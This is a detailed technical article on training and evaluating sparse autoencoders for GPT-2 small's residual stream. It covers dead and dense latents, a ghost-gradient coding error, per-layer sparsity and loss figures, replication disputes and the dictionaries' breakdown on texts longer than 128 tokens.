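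The L1 penalty is one cause of dead latents. In the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team describes a "constant struggle" with the penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction. The team was explaining why most latents in its very wide dictionaries fired extremely rarely. Nanda had noticed in a replication that the encoder columns of these latents pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder directions looked random. According to Anthropic, a latent with a useless output direction makes the loss worse whenever it fires, so training reduces its encoder weights, except those on inputs that are almost constant, which act as an extra negative bias. Those dictionaries take their input from the neurons of a feed-forward block, so the details may differ in the residual stream, but Bloom's dictionaries have the same subtracted bias.

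Dense latents, the opposite problem, fire on more than 1% of tokens, and sometimes more than 10%. They are usually hard to interpret, but they greatly improve the reconstruction. A run with many of them can therefore have excellent summary metrics, which misled Bloom in earlier runs. Some fairly dense latents are harmless, such as one that fires on tokens beginning with a space.

A smaller L1 coefficient leaves fewer dead latents but more dense ones, and Bloom found avoiding both problems at once "a bit of an art form". To judge a run, Bloom plotted each latent's firing frequency on a logarithmic scale and looked for most latents to fire on between about one token in 1,000 and one in 10,000 or 100,000. Many dead latents meant that the L1 coefficient was too high.

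In earlier runs, Bloom resampled dead latents three times during training, giving them new weights. Each time, the loss jumped and took a while to settle. For the release, Bloom replaced resampling with a learning-rate warm-up, a better starting value for the decoder bias, and ghost gradients.

Training began with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose from a low value to its full value over the first 5,000 steps, about 7% of the run. Conmy had found that this kept latents from dying early. Early in training, latents have not yet settled on useful directions, so a large step can easily push a latent's score below zero on every token. Bloom never tested the warm-up separately from ghost gradients in the new recipe, but in earlier runs the warm-up had made a fairly large difference to how often latents fired.

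The decoder bias started at the geometric median of the activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers move it much less than they move the mean, which minimizes total squared distance. This matters because a few vectors in GPT-2 small's residual stream are far longer than the rest. If the bias starts far from most of the activations, the latents have to correct for the offset on every token, which is probably how some dense latents arise.

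Bloom saw fewer dense latents after making this change, which Anthropic had recommended from the start. In some finished dictionaries, the learned bias was also fairly close to the geometric median of about 250,000 random activations, and closer to it than to their mean. This evidence is informal, and Bloom noted that starting at the mean was possibly just as good.

### Ghost gradients and the coding error

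Ghost gradients came from the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which Bloom had read roughly a week before the release. The method gives dead latents a gradient based on how well they could reconstruct what the living latents miss.

1. It computes the residual, which is the original vector minus the reconstruction.
2. It runs the autoencoder a second time with only the dead latents, using an exponential in place of ReLU.
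3. It rescales their combined output to half the length of the residual, treating the scaling factor as a constant.
4. It computes the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. It rescales this error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction term and adds it to the loss.

The method uses an exponential because its value and slope are always positive, so even a latent with a negative score gets a gradient. The rescaled output is only half as long as the residual, so lengthening it generally reduces the error, and the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' scores until they fire on real tokens. Anthropic reported that the method left very few dead latents, often none, and worked at least as well as resampling for the same number of live latents. It roughly doubled the compute needed for the autoencoder, which Anthropic considered worthwhile because more than half of the latents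 in a very large dictionary can die even with resampling.

Anthropic counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. Bloom waited 5,000 steps, or about 20 million tokens, so the ghost term could not take effect before the warm-up was over. Bloom kept the warm-up for this reason.

A reader found an error in Bloom's ghost gradient code within a day of the release. The code computed exp(ReLU(score)) instead of exp(score). For any negative score, ReLU gives 0 and the exponential gives 1, so the derivative is zero, as it was without ghost gradients.

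Take one dead latent with a score of −2, and suppose that the residual has length 1 and lies along the latent's direction.

| | exp(score) | exp(ReLU(score)) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost activation | 0.135 | 1 |
| Derivative of the activation | 0.135 | 0 |
| Factor that scales the output to length 0.5 | 3.69 | 0.5 |
| Output after scaling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error against the residual | 0.25 | 0.25 |
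| Derivative of the error with respect to the score | −0.5 | 0 |

Both versions give the same error in this case, so a plot of the ghost loss would not reveal the fault. In the correct version, the derivative of the error with respect to the score is negative, so training raises the score and moves the latent towards firing. The faulty version leaves the score unchanged but still gives the decoder direction a gradient, because the ghost output depends on that direction. A dead latent's decoder direction could therefore turn towards something the dictionary failed to reconstruct, but its encoder could not learn when to fire.

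Bloom announced the error at the top of the post, said it made the good results "a-priori quite surprising", and ran experiments to find out what had happened. In a second update, Bloom reported that ghost gradients had not been working as intended but that the dictionaries were still quite good. The later layers had few dead latents because the dictionaries were smaller. Bloom had cut the size from about 50,000 latents to about 25,000 after ghost gradients appeared to work, and had credited ghost gradients with an improvement that came largely from the smaller size. Bloom also found that a corrected version of ghost gradients reduced the number of dead latents further.

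In effect, Bloom trained the released dictionaries without working ghost gradients. This is consistent with layers 0 to 3, where 14–20% of the latents are dead. Working ghost gradients might have revived some of them. The training report also mentions "very strange oscillations" during training with ghost gradients, which didn't seem to affect the quality of the dictionaries.

### The cost of a run

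Bloom's earlier recipe took about 20 hours to train 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens. The new recipe trained 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens in 3 hours, with similar variance explained, sparsity and model loss when the reconstructions were substituted in. The same post also gives the earlier time as "12+ hours", so the new recipe was roughly four to seven times as fast. The 20-hour run cost about $10 on an A6000, a workstation graphics card. At that rate, all twelve dictionaries would have cost about $20.

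Bloom credited ghost gradients with much of the saving, reasoning that they removed the need for resampling and the long training that went with it. The error in the code means this explanation can't be right. The layer 8 runs in Bloom's logs, which all used 300 million tokens, help to show where the saving came from.

| Latents | Running time | Reconstruction term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
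| 768 | 1 h 59 min | 0.0250 | 0.0376 |
| 6,144 | 2 h 17 min | 0.0148 | 0.0277 |
| 24,576 | 3 h 16 min | 0.0113 | 0.0228 |
| 49,152 | 4 h 23 min | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 98,304 | 7 h 5 min | 0.0094 | 0.0211 |

Even the smallest dictionary took two hours to train, presumably because most of that time went on running GPT-2 small to produce the activations. This would also explain why halving the dictionary from 49,152 latents to 24,576 saved only about a quarter of the time. At the speed of the 49,152-latent run, 1 billion tokens would take nearly 15 hours. Most of the time saved therefore came from using less text rather than from shrinking the dictionary.

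A dictionary of this size apparently didn't need 1 billion tokens, with or without ghost gradients. Conmy had already trained most of the dictionaries for one-layer models on about 245 million tokens, compared with the 20 billion Anthropic used, and had found that quality and sparsity generally levelled off.

The table also gives some support for using 24,576 latents. Doubling the size lowers the total loss by 6% and adds more than an hour to the run. Doubling it again lowers the loss by less than 2%. A lower loss does not by itself make the latents easier to interpret, so these figures can't show which size is best for research.

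### What later practice kept

Ghost gradients fell out of favor within a few months. Anthropic also found a bug in its version, which had treated every latent as dead for the first steps of training. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The February notes reporting this also described ghost gradients as a big improvement on one-layer models, but said they made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. Both the January and February notes now refer readers to the March 2024 issue for the team's changed views. A later recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Bloom's library, SAELens, has since dropped ghost gradients too.

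Researchers kept the gradual start but applied it to the sparsity penalty. In the same later recipe, the penalty's coefficient rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. This addresses the cause of early latent deaths more directly, since there is almost no penalty while the latents are still learning their directions. By Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the rise lasted all of training. The learning rate now falls to zero over the last fifth of the run, whereas Bloom kept it constant. The current training example in SAELens also warms up the sparsity coefficient.

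Like ghost gradients, Anthropic's 2025 training method gives a gradient to latents that don't fire, but it does so more simply. It adds a very small penalty for each of these latents, which pushes the latent's score up towards its threshold without a second pass through the autoencoder. The encoder biases start at values that make each latent fire at a chosen rate, with about 10,000 latents firing on each token at first. Anthropic considered this initialization important for avoiding dead latents.

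In his later runs, Bloom also replaced the geometric median with the mean as the starting value for the decoder bias. Anthropic's 2025 recipe starts it at zero. Shuffling the training data is still standard.

A simpler solution than Bloom's to the problem of activation length is now common. Before training, Anthropic multiplies all the activations by one constant so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small. A given L1 coefficient then has about the same effect in every model and layer. On this scale, Bloom's L1 coefficient would be roughly 0.061 × 27.7 ≈ 1.7, while the SAELens example uses 5 with normalised activations. Bloom's coefficient was therefore moderate by later standards, although the SAELens example is for a different model and the right value varies.

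A single scaling constant does not even out the differences in length between tokens' activations. Bloom's loss partly did, by dividing each token's error by the length of that token's activation. Handling these differences remains a research problem. *Size Doesn't Matter* (ICML 2026) argues that a long activation vector raises the scores of all latents together, so long vectors take up more of the available latents regardless of their content. The paper replaces the usual score with a learned mix of direction and length, which could have returned to the usual score during training but never did. Bloom's encoders use the usual score, so length still affects which latents fire on a given token, even though the loss adjusts for it.

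The largest change is in how researchers enforce sparsity. SAELens still trains ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty by default. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the guide to another current library, uses ReLU in its example "for simplicity" but notes that modern autoencoders often use JumpReLU or BatchTopK. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its score exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. TopK, an older relative of BatchTopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on each token and needs no L1 coefficient. BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. With either method, researchers can give all twelve layers the same number of active latents, so Lang's question about the coefficient would not have arisen.

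Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, covering seven types of autoencoder, including the ReLU type, on eight measures of usefulness. Most of the newer designs aimed for better reconstruction at a given sparsity, but this did not reliably lead to better results on the practical measures. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse on reconstruction and sparsity but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. An L1-trained dictionary like Bloom's is an old design by 2026 standards, but its reconstruction figures alone aren't enough to determine how much worse it is for a particular use.

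## Sparsity and reconstruction figures, layer by layer

Bloom trained all twelve dictionaries with the same settings, but they came out quite different. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists five measurements for each. The table below repeats them and adds the number of dead latents, calculated from the share that are alive, and the rise in loss over the unmodified model, whose loss Bloom gives as 3.3 nats.

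| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) | Latents alive | Dead latents | Substituted loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 4.58 | 80.0% | 4,915 | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 41.04 | 83.4% | 4,080 | 3.33 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 51.88 | 80.0% | 4,915 | 3.37 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 74.96 | 86.3% | 3,367 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
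| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 90.23 | 97.7% | 565 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 108.59 | 99.7% | 74 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 136.07 | 100% | 0 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 138.05 | 100% | 0 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 167.35 | 100% | 0 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 198.42 | 100% | 0 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 215.11 | 100% | 0 | 3.52 | 0.22 |
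| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 270.13 | 100% | 0 | 3.57 | 0.27 |

In the layer 6 autoencoder, about 50 of the 24,576 latents fire on an average token. Their activations add up to 136, an average of about 2.7 per active latent. The reconstruction captures 93.9% of the variance. Running blocks 6 to 11 on the reconstruction instead of the original vector raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.44 nats.

L0 rises with depth up to layer 9 and is lower at layers 10 and 11. Variance explained falls with depth to 91.1% at layer 10, then recovers to 93.3% at layer 11. The average activation of an active latent stays between 2.4 and 2.9 from layer 1 to layer 9, then rises to 4.0 at layer 10 and 4.6 at layer 11. At layer 0, where the residual stream holds only the token and position vectors, it is 0.37.

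### How Bloom measured each column

L0 and the sum of activations are plain averages over tokens. Bloom calculated variance explained by dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations and subtracting the result from 1.

The share of latents counted as alive depends on how much text the measurement covers, because a rare latent looks dead in a short sample. The training logs that jbloom posted for a companion set of layer 8 runs show a sampling window of 1,000 training steps, or about 4.1 million tokens. If Bloom measured the release over the same window, a latent that fires once in a million tokens had about a 98% chance of showing up. In his attempt to replicate the release's figures, Sam Marks counted live latents over only 8,192 tokens and found 46% to 54% alive at layer 1, against Bloom's 83.4%. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens has about a 44% chance of not firing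 in a sample that size, so Marks's sample was far too small. Marks had already guessed that Bloom's figure was correct.

The loss column is less reliable. When Marks questioned it, Bloom first thought the numbers came from one very small batch at the end of training and so might be noisy. Bloom reran some of the dictionaries on more batches and found nothing alarming, and Marks's much higher losses turned out to come from longer texts. Still, the second decimal place is not very reliable. Layer 3, at 3.48, looks worse than the six layers after it, but that may be noise. Bloom also gives the unmodified model's loss to only one decimal place, so the true value could be anywhere from 3.25 to 3.35. Every rise in the last column could therefore be off by up to 0.05, which is more than the rise itself at layers 0 and 1.

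### Reading the loss column

Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, makes a rise in loss easier to picture. GPT-2 small's loss of 3.3 nats gives a perplexity of 27, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 27 equally likely tokens. Substituting the layer 11 reconstruction raises perplexity to 35.5, 1.3 times the original. In layers 4 to 9, the rise of about 0.15 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.16.

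The loss doesn't closely follow variance explained. Variance explained is two percentage points higher at layer 11 than at layer 10, but the loss is also higher. It is 97% at layer 3 and only 92% at layer 9, yet the losses are about the same. Variance explained ignores which directions the later blocks depend on, so it doesn't measure how much of the information GPT-2 small uses is preserved at a given layer.

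### Dead latents, and a slip in the summary

The layer shares add up to about 17,900 dead latents out of 294,912, or 6%, and layers 0 to 3 hold 96% of them. In layers 0 and 2, one in five latents never fires. Bloom's summary says the dictionaries have very few dead latents, mainly in the early layers, which is fair for layers 4 to 11 but less so for the earlier ones.

The input to the layer 0 dictionary contains only token and position information, but GPT-2's vocabulary alone has 50,257 tokens, about twice as many as the dictionary has latents. The dead latents are therefore more likely to be a side effect of training than a sign that the other 19,661 already cover everything in the input.

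The summary also gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but the table gives 12.24. The 5 probably comes from the neighbouring column, where the sum of activations at layer 0 is 4.58. Bloom says L0 rises by about 5 to 10 per layer, but the increases range from 2.4 between layers 0 and 1 to 10.5 between layers 4 and 5. The table is the better source for quoting these figures.

### How often individual latents fire

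L0 is an average, so very different dictionaries can have the same L0. Bloom therefore paid more attention to each layer's histogram of log10 firing frequency. In a healthy dictionary, most latents fall in the range from −5 or −4 to −3. Zero has no logarithm, so the code adds a tiny constant before taking the log, and all the latents that never fire appear in one spike at the far left.

L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies of all 24,576 latents in the histogram, so a latent that fires on 1% of tokens contributes 0.01. Fifty latents that fired on every token would give an L0 of 50 even if the others almost never fired.

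By the same arithmetic, L0 would be 24.6 if every latent fired exactly once per 1,000 tokens, the upper limit of Bloom's healthy range (−3 on the log10 scale). L0 is higher than that from layer 3 onwards, so each of those dictionaries must have latents that fire more often. At layer 9, an average token activates 71 latents. At most 24.6 of these can be latents that fire once per 1,000 tokens or less, so at least 46 must fire more often, though few of them pass the threshold for dense latents.

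In Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, dense latents disappear after layer 5, while the right-hand peak of the histogram grows with every layer. Bloom compared this growth with the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where the peak near −4 grew and moved left as they trained larger dictionaries. In GPT-2 small, the dictionary size is fixed and the peak grows without moving left. This fits the suggestion that later layers hold more features, which would also explain the rising L0. Bloom thought those layers might need larger dictionaries.

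The ideal L0 is unknown. Bloom once thought it was much lower, but came to accept higher values after spot checks in which latents from high-L0 dictionaries still looked interpretable. In the comments, a researcher who had worked with Nanda on a small circuit similarly reported that a dictionary with an L0 of 50, cut down to its ten strongest latents on each prompt, did better on their task and was easier to interpret than a dictionary trained to an L0 of 10.

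Bloom doubted that the weaker latents on a token are mostly noise, because of a small experiment with a residual-stream autoencoder and one attention head that attended to "Mary" rather than "John". When Bloom kept only the strongest few latents in the reconstruction, three were enough to keep the head attending to "Mary". After Bloom changed "John" to "Martha", it took more than three. The weaker latents seem to matter when the model has to distinguish similar things, so L0 can't simply be reduced by keeping only the latents with the clearest meaning.

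### The missing mean

Marks also found a mistake in how Bloom computed variance explained. Bloom's code squared the activations without first subtracting their mean, which made the total too large. Dividing the error by this total makes the reconstruction look better than it is.

Suppose a single coordinate takes the values 9 and 11 on two tokens, and the reconstruction misses each by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5. Without centring, the total sum of squares is 81 + 121 = 202, so the reconstruction appears to explain 99.75% of the variance. Subtracting the mean of 10 reduces that total to 1 + 1 = 2, and the true figure is 75%.

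Bloom agreed that the centring was missing, recomputed the figure for the two layers Marks had tested, 1 and 7, and reported results very similar to the originals. The mean must therefore have been a small part of the total in Bloom's data, unlike in the example. Marks's centred figures were lower than those in the release, at 95% against 98.4% for layer 1 and 86% against 93.1% for layer 7, but Marks used longer texts than the dictionaries were trained on. Bloom didn't report recomputed figures for the other ten layers.

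### Why "loss recovered" looks so good

Many papers don't report the substituted loss itself. They report a score, often called loss recovered, that places it on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model performs as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and a score of 0 means it performs as badly as when the activations are replaced by zeros (zero ablation).

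The score comes from work on feed-forward blocks, where zero ablation is mild because it removes only one block's contribution and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. If removing a block raised the loss by 0.3 nats, a dictionary whose reconstruction raised it by 0.15 would score 50%. Setting the residual stream to zero is far more drastic, because it erases the token, its position and everything the earlier blocks have computed. In Bloom's logs for layer 8, the loss after zero ablation, which sets the bottom of the scale, is 11.28 nats. That is worse than the 10.82 nats a model would get by giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability.

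The two reference points are 8 nats apart, so almost any dictionary gets a high score. If the original loss is 3.3, the scores jbloom logged at layer 8 convert back into nats as follows.

| Latents | Loss recovered | Implied rise in loss | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 89.6% | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 6,144 | 96.6% | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 24,576 | 97.8% | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| 98,304 | 98.2% | 0.15 | 1.16 |

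The dictionary that scores 90% against a zero-ablation baseline more than doubles the model's perplexity. Bloom warned in the training report that zero ablation makes much less sense as a baseline for the residual stream than for feed-forward blocks. The release post gives the substituted loss directly, which is less misleading.

The table is also relevant to Bloom's idea of training larger dictionaries for later layers, which a commenter had suggested as an easy experiment. At layer 8, quadrupling the dictionary from 24,576 to 98,304 latents removes only about a sixth of the rise in loss caused by reconstruction.

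Loss recovered can also be measured against mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their mean instead of zeros. For a layer 8 dictionary with 24,576 latents, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.5% of the loss recovered against zero ablation and 96.3% against mean ablation. Both scores look excellent, but the second is lower because mean ablation raises the loss less than zero ablation does, so the same rise in loss from using the dictionary is a larger share of it.

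### Is a rise of up to 0.3 nats small?

The commenter who objected to Bloom's "pretty good" by comparing the 0.3-nat rise with the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B also worried about inserting several dictionaries at once. Anyone following a computation through several layers has to do this, and the errors would presumably add up, possibly worse than linearly. The table covers one dictionary at a time, and its twelve rises sum to 1.67 nats. If they simply added, the loss would be about 5 nats and the perplexity more than five times normal. The total could be smaller if neighbouring dictionaries miss the same parts of the stream, or larger if each dictionary handles its predecessor's distorted output badly. Bloom hadn't tried more than one dictionary at a time, but had once or twice watched the activations after inserting one and found that errors from earlier layers propagated.

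The person who faulted the Pythia comparison for mixing texts and tokenizers still thought it was probably roughly right. They suggested a cleaner test, attaching dictionaries to GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large and comparing the result with the smaller models in the same family. GPT-2 small is the smallest model in that family, so this release can't be tested that way. A commenter also recalled an earlier experiment on one layer of GPT-2 small in which loss rose very little on most passages and much more on a long tail of them. If Bloom's dictionaries behave similarly, the average rise of 0.15 nats is a poor guide to the rise on any particular token.

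Another reply questioned whether the loss matters. A comparison with smaller models would be fair if the aim were to replace the whole model with something that performs well on every kind of text. Explaining how GPT-2 small does one narrow task, or using a few latents to monitor or steer a model, doesn't require such a replacement.

The objector answered that a dictionary that works only on narrow sets of text may not have found the variables the network really uses. In the extreme case of a single token, one direction reconstructs the activations perfectly, but an explanation of the whole network based on that direction would fail on the next prompt. The objector also argued that a network has limited parameters and must reuse general procedures across many tasks, so a set of latents that needs a different explanation for each task has probably missed those procedures. The objector considered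 low loss across all text a minimum requirement, and would not trust predictions about new behaviour on that basis alone.

The reply was that much of language models' ability may come from a huge number of separate heuristics, and that explanations of narrow tasks can generalise fairly well. For instance, studying how GPT-2 small completes the John-and-Mary sentences led to adversarial examples. The replier admitted that neither side could prove its view of how models work. For a user of Bloom's dictionaries, the disagreement matters most for claims about mechanisms. Looking up which latents fire on a token doesn't require a perfect reconstruction. But claiming that a handful of latents accounts for what a later layer does assumes that whatever the reconstruction misses is irrelevant to that layer, and a rise of 0.15 nats is evidence that some of it matters.

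Bloom offered to narrow the claim, but the post kept its original wording. Bloom was also bothered that sparse autoencoders didn't recover more of the model's performance. To check the loss figures, Bloom later sampled text from GPT-2 small with a dictionary inserted and found it about as good as the model's usual output.

### Loss as lost training compute

Other interpretability researchers have since argued that nats are the wrong unit, because improving a good model takes much more compute than improving a bad one. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. They prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the substituted loss. One of them, extrapolating from scaling laws, estimated that a model with a state-of-the-art dictionary inserted into its residual stream usually performed like one trained on less than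 a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the original compute. The best reported case was an OpenAI dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, at about a tenth.

Nobody in that discussion converted Bloom's figures into equivalent training compute, but the Pythia comparison allows a very rough estimate. The Pythia models trained on the same text, so the larger one used about seven times as much compute to reach a loss 0.3 nats lower. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of compute, a rise of 0.15 nats is equivalent to dividing compute by about 2.6, and the 0.27 nats at layer 11 to dividing it by about 5.6. With a middle-layer dictionary inserted, GPT-2 small would then perform like a model trained with about 40% of its compute. That is better than the critics' range, partly because GPT-2 small is a weak model and its performance has less room to fall.

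The mismatch in texts and tokenizers that weakened the original comparison also weakens this estimate. Converting losses to compute also requires the right scaling curve for the model, which one researcher objected is usually hard to find. That researcher preferred to report the change in loss directly and to judge dictionaries by how useful they are on later tasks. Even the critics agreed that a low loss isn't enough, since the stream's own 768 coordinates reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything.

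### A second layer 8 dictionary with the same settings

Leask, Bloom and colleagues used eight layer 8 dictionaries with the same sizes and settings as Bloom's companion runs. The one with 24,576 latents should therefore be close to a repeat of the released layer 8 dictionary, but its L0 is 42.9, compared with 65.47 for the released one.

None of the obvious causes explains the difference. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask about the same runs, lists the same hook point as the release, the stream entering block 8, so the two dictionaries read the same vectors. Bloom, as jbloom, describes the training in *Feature Splitting SAEs* as "Identical method". L0 stays between 42 and 44 for every dictionary size from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, so size isn't the cause. An unlucky random start is also improbable, because six separate runs landed that close together.

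Different evaluation text could explain part of the 34% gap at layer 8. For the released layer 7 dictionary, Marks measured an L0 of 59.2 on OpenWebText and 65.4 on other text, a difference of about 10%. The OpenWebText figure is close to the 57.29 that Bloom lists for layer 7, so there is no reason to suspect that the release overstates L0 in general.

The two dictionaries seem to differ as they would if the later run had used a stronger sparsity penalty. Fewer latents fire in the later run, and its logged activations sum to 143, against 167 in the release. Its reconstruction is also a little worse, raising the loss by 0.18 nats by the logged score, or 0.20 by the score that Leask and colleagues give, against 0.15 in the release. A change in how Bloom's code scaled the reconstruction error would have this effect without altering any of the logged settings. Bloom also repaired the ghost gradients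 after the release, but none of the released latents at layer 8 were dead, so the repair had little to change there. No published record confirms what caused the difference.

Neither dictionary is clearly better on these numbers. A commenter under Bussmann and Leask's post advised always judging reconstruction error and L0 together, because they had found it very easy to misjudge runs in which one improved and the other got worse. Users of the layer 8 dictionaries should check which of the two a paper used. Both have 24,576 latents and share many settings, but a result about how many latents fire on a token in one won't apply to the other.

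### A third figure for layer 7

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) use the released layer 7 dictionary as a baseline for a new design in *Shaped SAEs*. They report its L0 as about 62 in the main text and about 54 in their table of baselines, while Bloom reports 57.29. The higher figure could come from evaluating on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text on which they trained their own dictionaries, since Marks's measurements show that L0 varies with the evaluation text, but there is no obvious explanation for the lower one.

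The discrepancy matters because Noroozi and colleagues set their own dictionaries to 64 active latents per token to match the baseline. That is about 12% more than the baseline uses by Bloom's count, and about 19% more than the 54 in their table. Extra active latents generally make reconstruction easier, so a small advantage in reconstruction could come from the mismatch rather than from the new design.

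## What happens outside the training conditions

The dictionaries break down on texts longer than the 128 tokens Bloom trained on, and those for the early layers do worst. The problem came to light when Sam Marks tried to reproduce Bloom's loss figures.

### The replication dispute

Marks, who also trains sparse autoencoders, picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random and evaluated Bloom's dictionaries for them with his own code. He posted the results under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The number of active latents and the sum of their activations were close to Bloom's figures, but the substituted loss was far higher.

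| Layer | Bloom's substituted loss | Marks, first set of texts | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

At a loss of 6.45 nats, GPT-2 small is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 630 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 normally. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or Bloom's. His first guess was padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Filler is easy to predict, so including it in the average would make Bloom's loss misleadingly low. Bloom replied that the data had hardly any padding.

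Bloom thought there was an 80% chance of a simple bug. He considered it most likely that Marks had read the wrong hook, followed by heavy padding and then a different dataset. But Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from TransformerLens. Marks then repeated the test on OpenWebText, the text used to train Bloom's dictionaries, and the loss at layer 1 got worse. Bloom also tried Marks's Pythia dictionaries, which led to the mistaken explanation involving the missing bias subtraction.

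Logan Riggs, another researcher, loaded Bloom's dictionaries and got figures close to Bloom's, except that performance fell markedly after token 128. This explained the discrepancy, because Bloom's code cut every text at 128 tokens and Marks's did not. When Marks applied the same cut, he reproduced Bloom's results, so both sets of loss figures had been correct for the texts they were measured on. Marks's averages included the first 128 tokens, where the dictionaries work, so the loss on later tokens must have been higher than the table shows.

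Variance explained gave little warning, since it was still 95% at layer 1 in the same test that nearly doubled the loss.

Marks was torn about which metrics a release should report. He thought they should reflect that Bloom's dictionaries did well at the task they were trained for, but he also said that anyone who used them on ordinary text would find that "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". He suggested reporting the rise in loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths. The effect surprised Bloom, who planned runs on longer texts, partly to see whether they would also improve performance on the first 128 tokens.

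### Quality by position

Evan Anders and Bloom followed this up a few weeks after the release in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText at a context length of 1,024 and passed each layer's activations through that layer's autoencoder. For each position they recorded L0, the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the latent activations. In separate runs they replaced one layer's activations with the reconstructions and recorded the rise in loss. The sample is only about 98 passages, so the average at any single position is noisy.

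Every measure was reasonable up to position 128 and rose sharply beyond it. Reconstruction normally improves when more latents are active, but past position 128 it got worse even though many more latents fired. These effects were largest in layers 1 to 4, where the loss also rose most.

Anders first checked only positions that were powers of two, and everything above 128 looked terrible. Riggs suggested plotting every position, which showed that the failure was less abrupt in late layers. The layer 0 dictionary was good only up to the training length, while the dictionary for what Anders called layer 12, presumably layer 11, stayed good up to about 200 tokens.

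Unusually long activation vectors can't be the cause, because the vectors at late positions were slightly shorter than those at early ones. Anders and Bloom left the outlier at the first position out of this comparison.

### LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test

Average loss on web text can hide failures on particular tasks, so Anders and Bloom also used two benchmarks with known answers. One of them, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage a few sentences long. GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right on its own. Substituting reconstructions of an early layer's activations barely changed its accuracy, but substituting those of a late layer lowered it appreciably.

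The ordering of the layers on LAMBADA is close to the one in the loss column of Bloom's table, where layer 3 is worse than layer 4 and layer 11 is worst of all. Anders thought the two orderings differed, and described Bloom's loss as getting steadily worse up to layer 10 and improving a little at layer 11. That pattern matches the variance explained in Bloom's table, not the loss.

The rise in loss on a prompt did not predict whether the model would get the answer right. Its distribution was about the same whether the model answered correctly both with and without the dictionary, in only one of those conditions, or in neither. In a few cases, the dictionary lowered the probability of the correct word, but that word still became the model's top prediction because the words previously ranked above it lost even more probability.

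Anders and Bloom found no type of prompt that was hard for every dictionary. The model could do better on a question with one layer's reconstruction and worse with another's, and the results varied most around layers 3 and 9. To check whether particular latents were responsible, they took each latent and averaged the change in the correct answer's log-probability over all prompts where it was active in the last 32 tokens. Most latents were associated with a decrease and a few with an increase. These averages can't show which latents cause the errors, because every latent active on a prompt is assigned the effect of the whole reconstruction.

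Each question in the Children's Book Test consists of 20 sentences from a story and a further sentence with a word missing, which is well past 128 tokens. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 common-noun questions right. With an early layer's reconstructions it got almost none right, and with a late layer's it got roughly 28%, about two-thirds of its original accuracy. This is the reverse of the order of the layers on LAMBADA. Two separate faults would explain the reversal. On short texts, the dictionaries lose a little more of what the model needs as depth increases. On long texts, a much larger failure outweighs that trend and is worst in the early layers.

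### One dictionary's output as another's input

A dictionary can also receive unfamiliar input on short texts if an earlier dictionary has already altered the stream. Anders and Bloom replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, let the model continue, and ran each later layer's dictionary on the altered stream at that layer. They used only the first 100 positions, which avoided the length problem.

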